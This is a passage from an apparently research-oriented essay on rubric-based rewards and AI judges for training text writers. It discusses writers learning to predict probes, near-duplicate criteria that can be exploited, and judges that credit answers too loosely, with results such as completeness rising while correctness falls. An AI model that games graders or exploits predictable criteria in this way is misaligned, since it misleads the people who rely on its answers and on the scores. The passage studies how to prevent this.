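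The weak and strong judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, so adding more similar judges may not remove their shared faults. The panel only evaluated finished answers and gave no rewards. Evaluation is probably the best use of expensive judges, since a designer can afford to run them on a few hundred texts but not on every training attempt.

None of these experiments tested disclosure. The case for it rests on examples like the minister's briefing, which misled people only after an archivist filed it as a general summary. A five-word first line such as "Covers the dam's cost only" would have prevented the mistake. The label doesn't improve the text, but it lets later readers judge whether the text was meant for them.

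A designer with a small budget should start with disclosure and new draws, then add a final test with a different question writer and a better judge when there is more money. Drawing probes after writing makes the most sense in long training runs, where the writer has time to develop habits nobody foresaw.

### Can the writer predict fresh probes?

If one model generates all the probes, a writer can learn which questions it tends to produce. New draws would then be predictable, so *F* would measure much the same thing as *K*.

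Models' questions differ from people's. In *IntelliAsk* (2026), people rated questions about research papers for effort, evidence and grounding. Human-written questions scored 1.57 out of 3 in total, while the best model's scored 0.80. A second model may not help much if it asks the same shallow questions as the first.

Near-duplicate criteria make probes even more predictable. Suppose three criteria express the same requirement and training drops each one separately with a probability of one half. All three are dropped together only one time in eight, so the requirement can still be exploited the other seven times. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried dropping similar criteria as a group. In both subjects and at every model size, this worked better than dropping them separately.

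A designer can measure the problem by training with one question writer and testing with another and with a few dozen questions from real readers. Blind evaluation can keep developers from seeing the final questions, but it won't help if those questions came from the same question writer used in training.

### Can a writer learn from criteria it never sees?

People usually do better work when they know what others expect of them. The writer can know its readers, their needs and the kinds of question to expect without seeing the probes.

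Rewards can also teach a model criteria that it isn't shown. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), the model sees only a question, while the judge sees the criteria and a source passage. To measure how much a model learns this way, Mahmoud and colleagues had it write answers with the criteria in view, then calculated how much less likely it was to write the same answers without them. When a strong judge supplied the rewards, this difference kept shrinking until the end of training.

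The objection is right about a writer whose attempts all fail, which is the case that Lazear's argument for announcing questions fits best. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) offers a compromise in which the criteria guide the model only during training. The final test should show whether the model can manage without them.

### Do broad probes reward thin coverage?

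A writer that expects questions about everything may cover each topic too thinly to be useful. Mahmoud and colleagues found something close to this even with their stronger judge. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained medical model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts, but similar judges comparing overall quality preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

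About 90% of the weight in those rubrics rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% went to checking that an answer was true or left something out. The researchers think this imbalance encouraged long answers, though they haven't shown that it caused them.

A length limit alone doesn't solve the problem. Jeong and colleagues trained one writer on their prediction and grounding rewards without a reward for the final result. Its summaries of scientific papers averaged 63 supported claims, compared with 54 for the full method. But a judge found them more useful than an untrained writer's summaries in only 47% of comparisons, versus 73% for the full method.

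Whether broad probes favor thin texts depends on what earns credit. Suppose a source covers 12 topics with three facts each, and a note has room for 12 facts. A thin note gives one fact about every topic, while a deep note gives all three facts about four topics.

| What a probe requires | Thin note | Deep note |
|---|---|---|
| Any mention of the topic | 100% | 33% |
| One particular fact, chosen at random | 33% | 33% |
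| All three facts about the topic | 0% | 33% |

The thin note gets the higher score only if mentioning a point is enough to earn credit. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often give credit this loosely. In 33% of the 53,447 wrongly credited criteria they examined, the answer supplied only one of two required parts. In another 21%, the judge checked little more than the general topic.

Probes should match what readers do with the answer. Someone who wants to know which of 12 reports to open needs only a mention of each topic, so the thin note would be enough. A programmer who has to repair the CORS policy needs to know which policy is wrong, where it is and what it should allow, so a text should get full credit only if it states all three.
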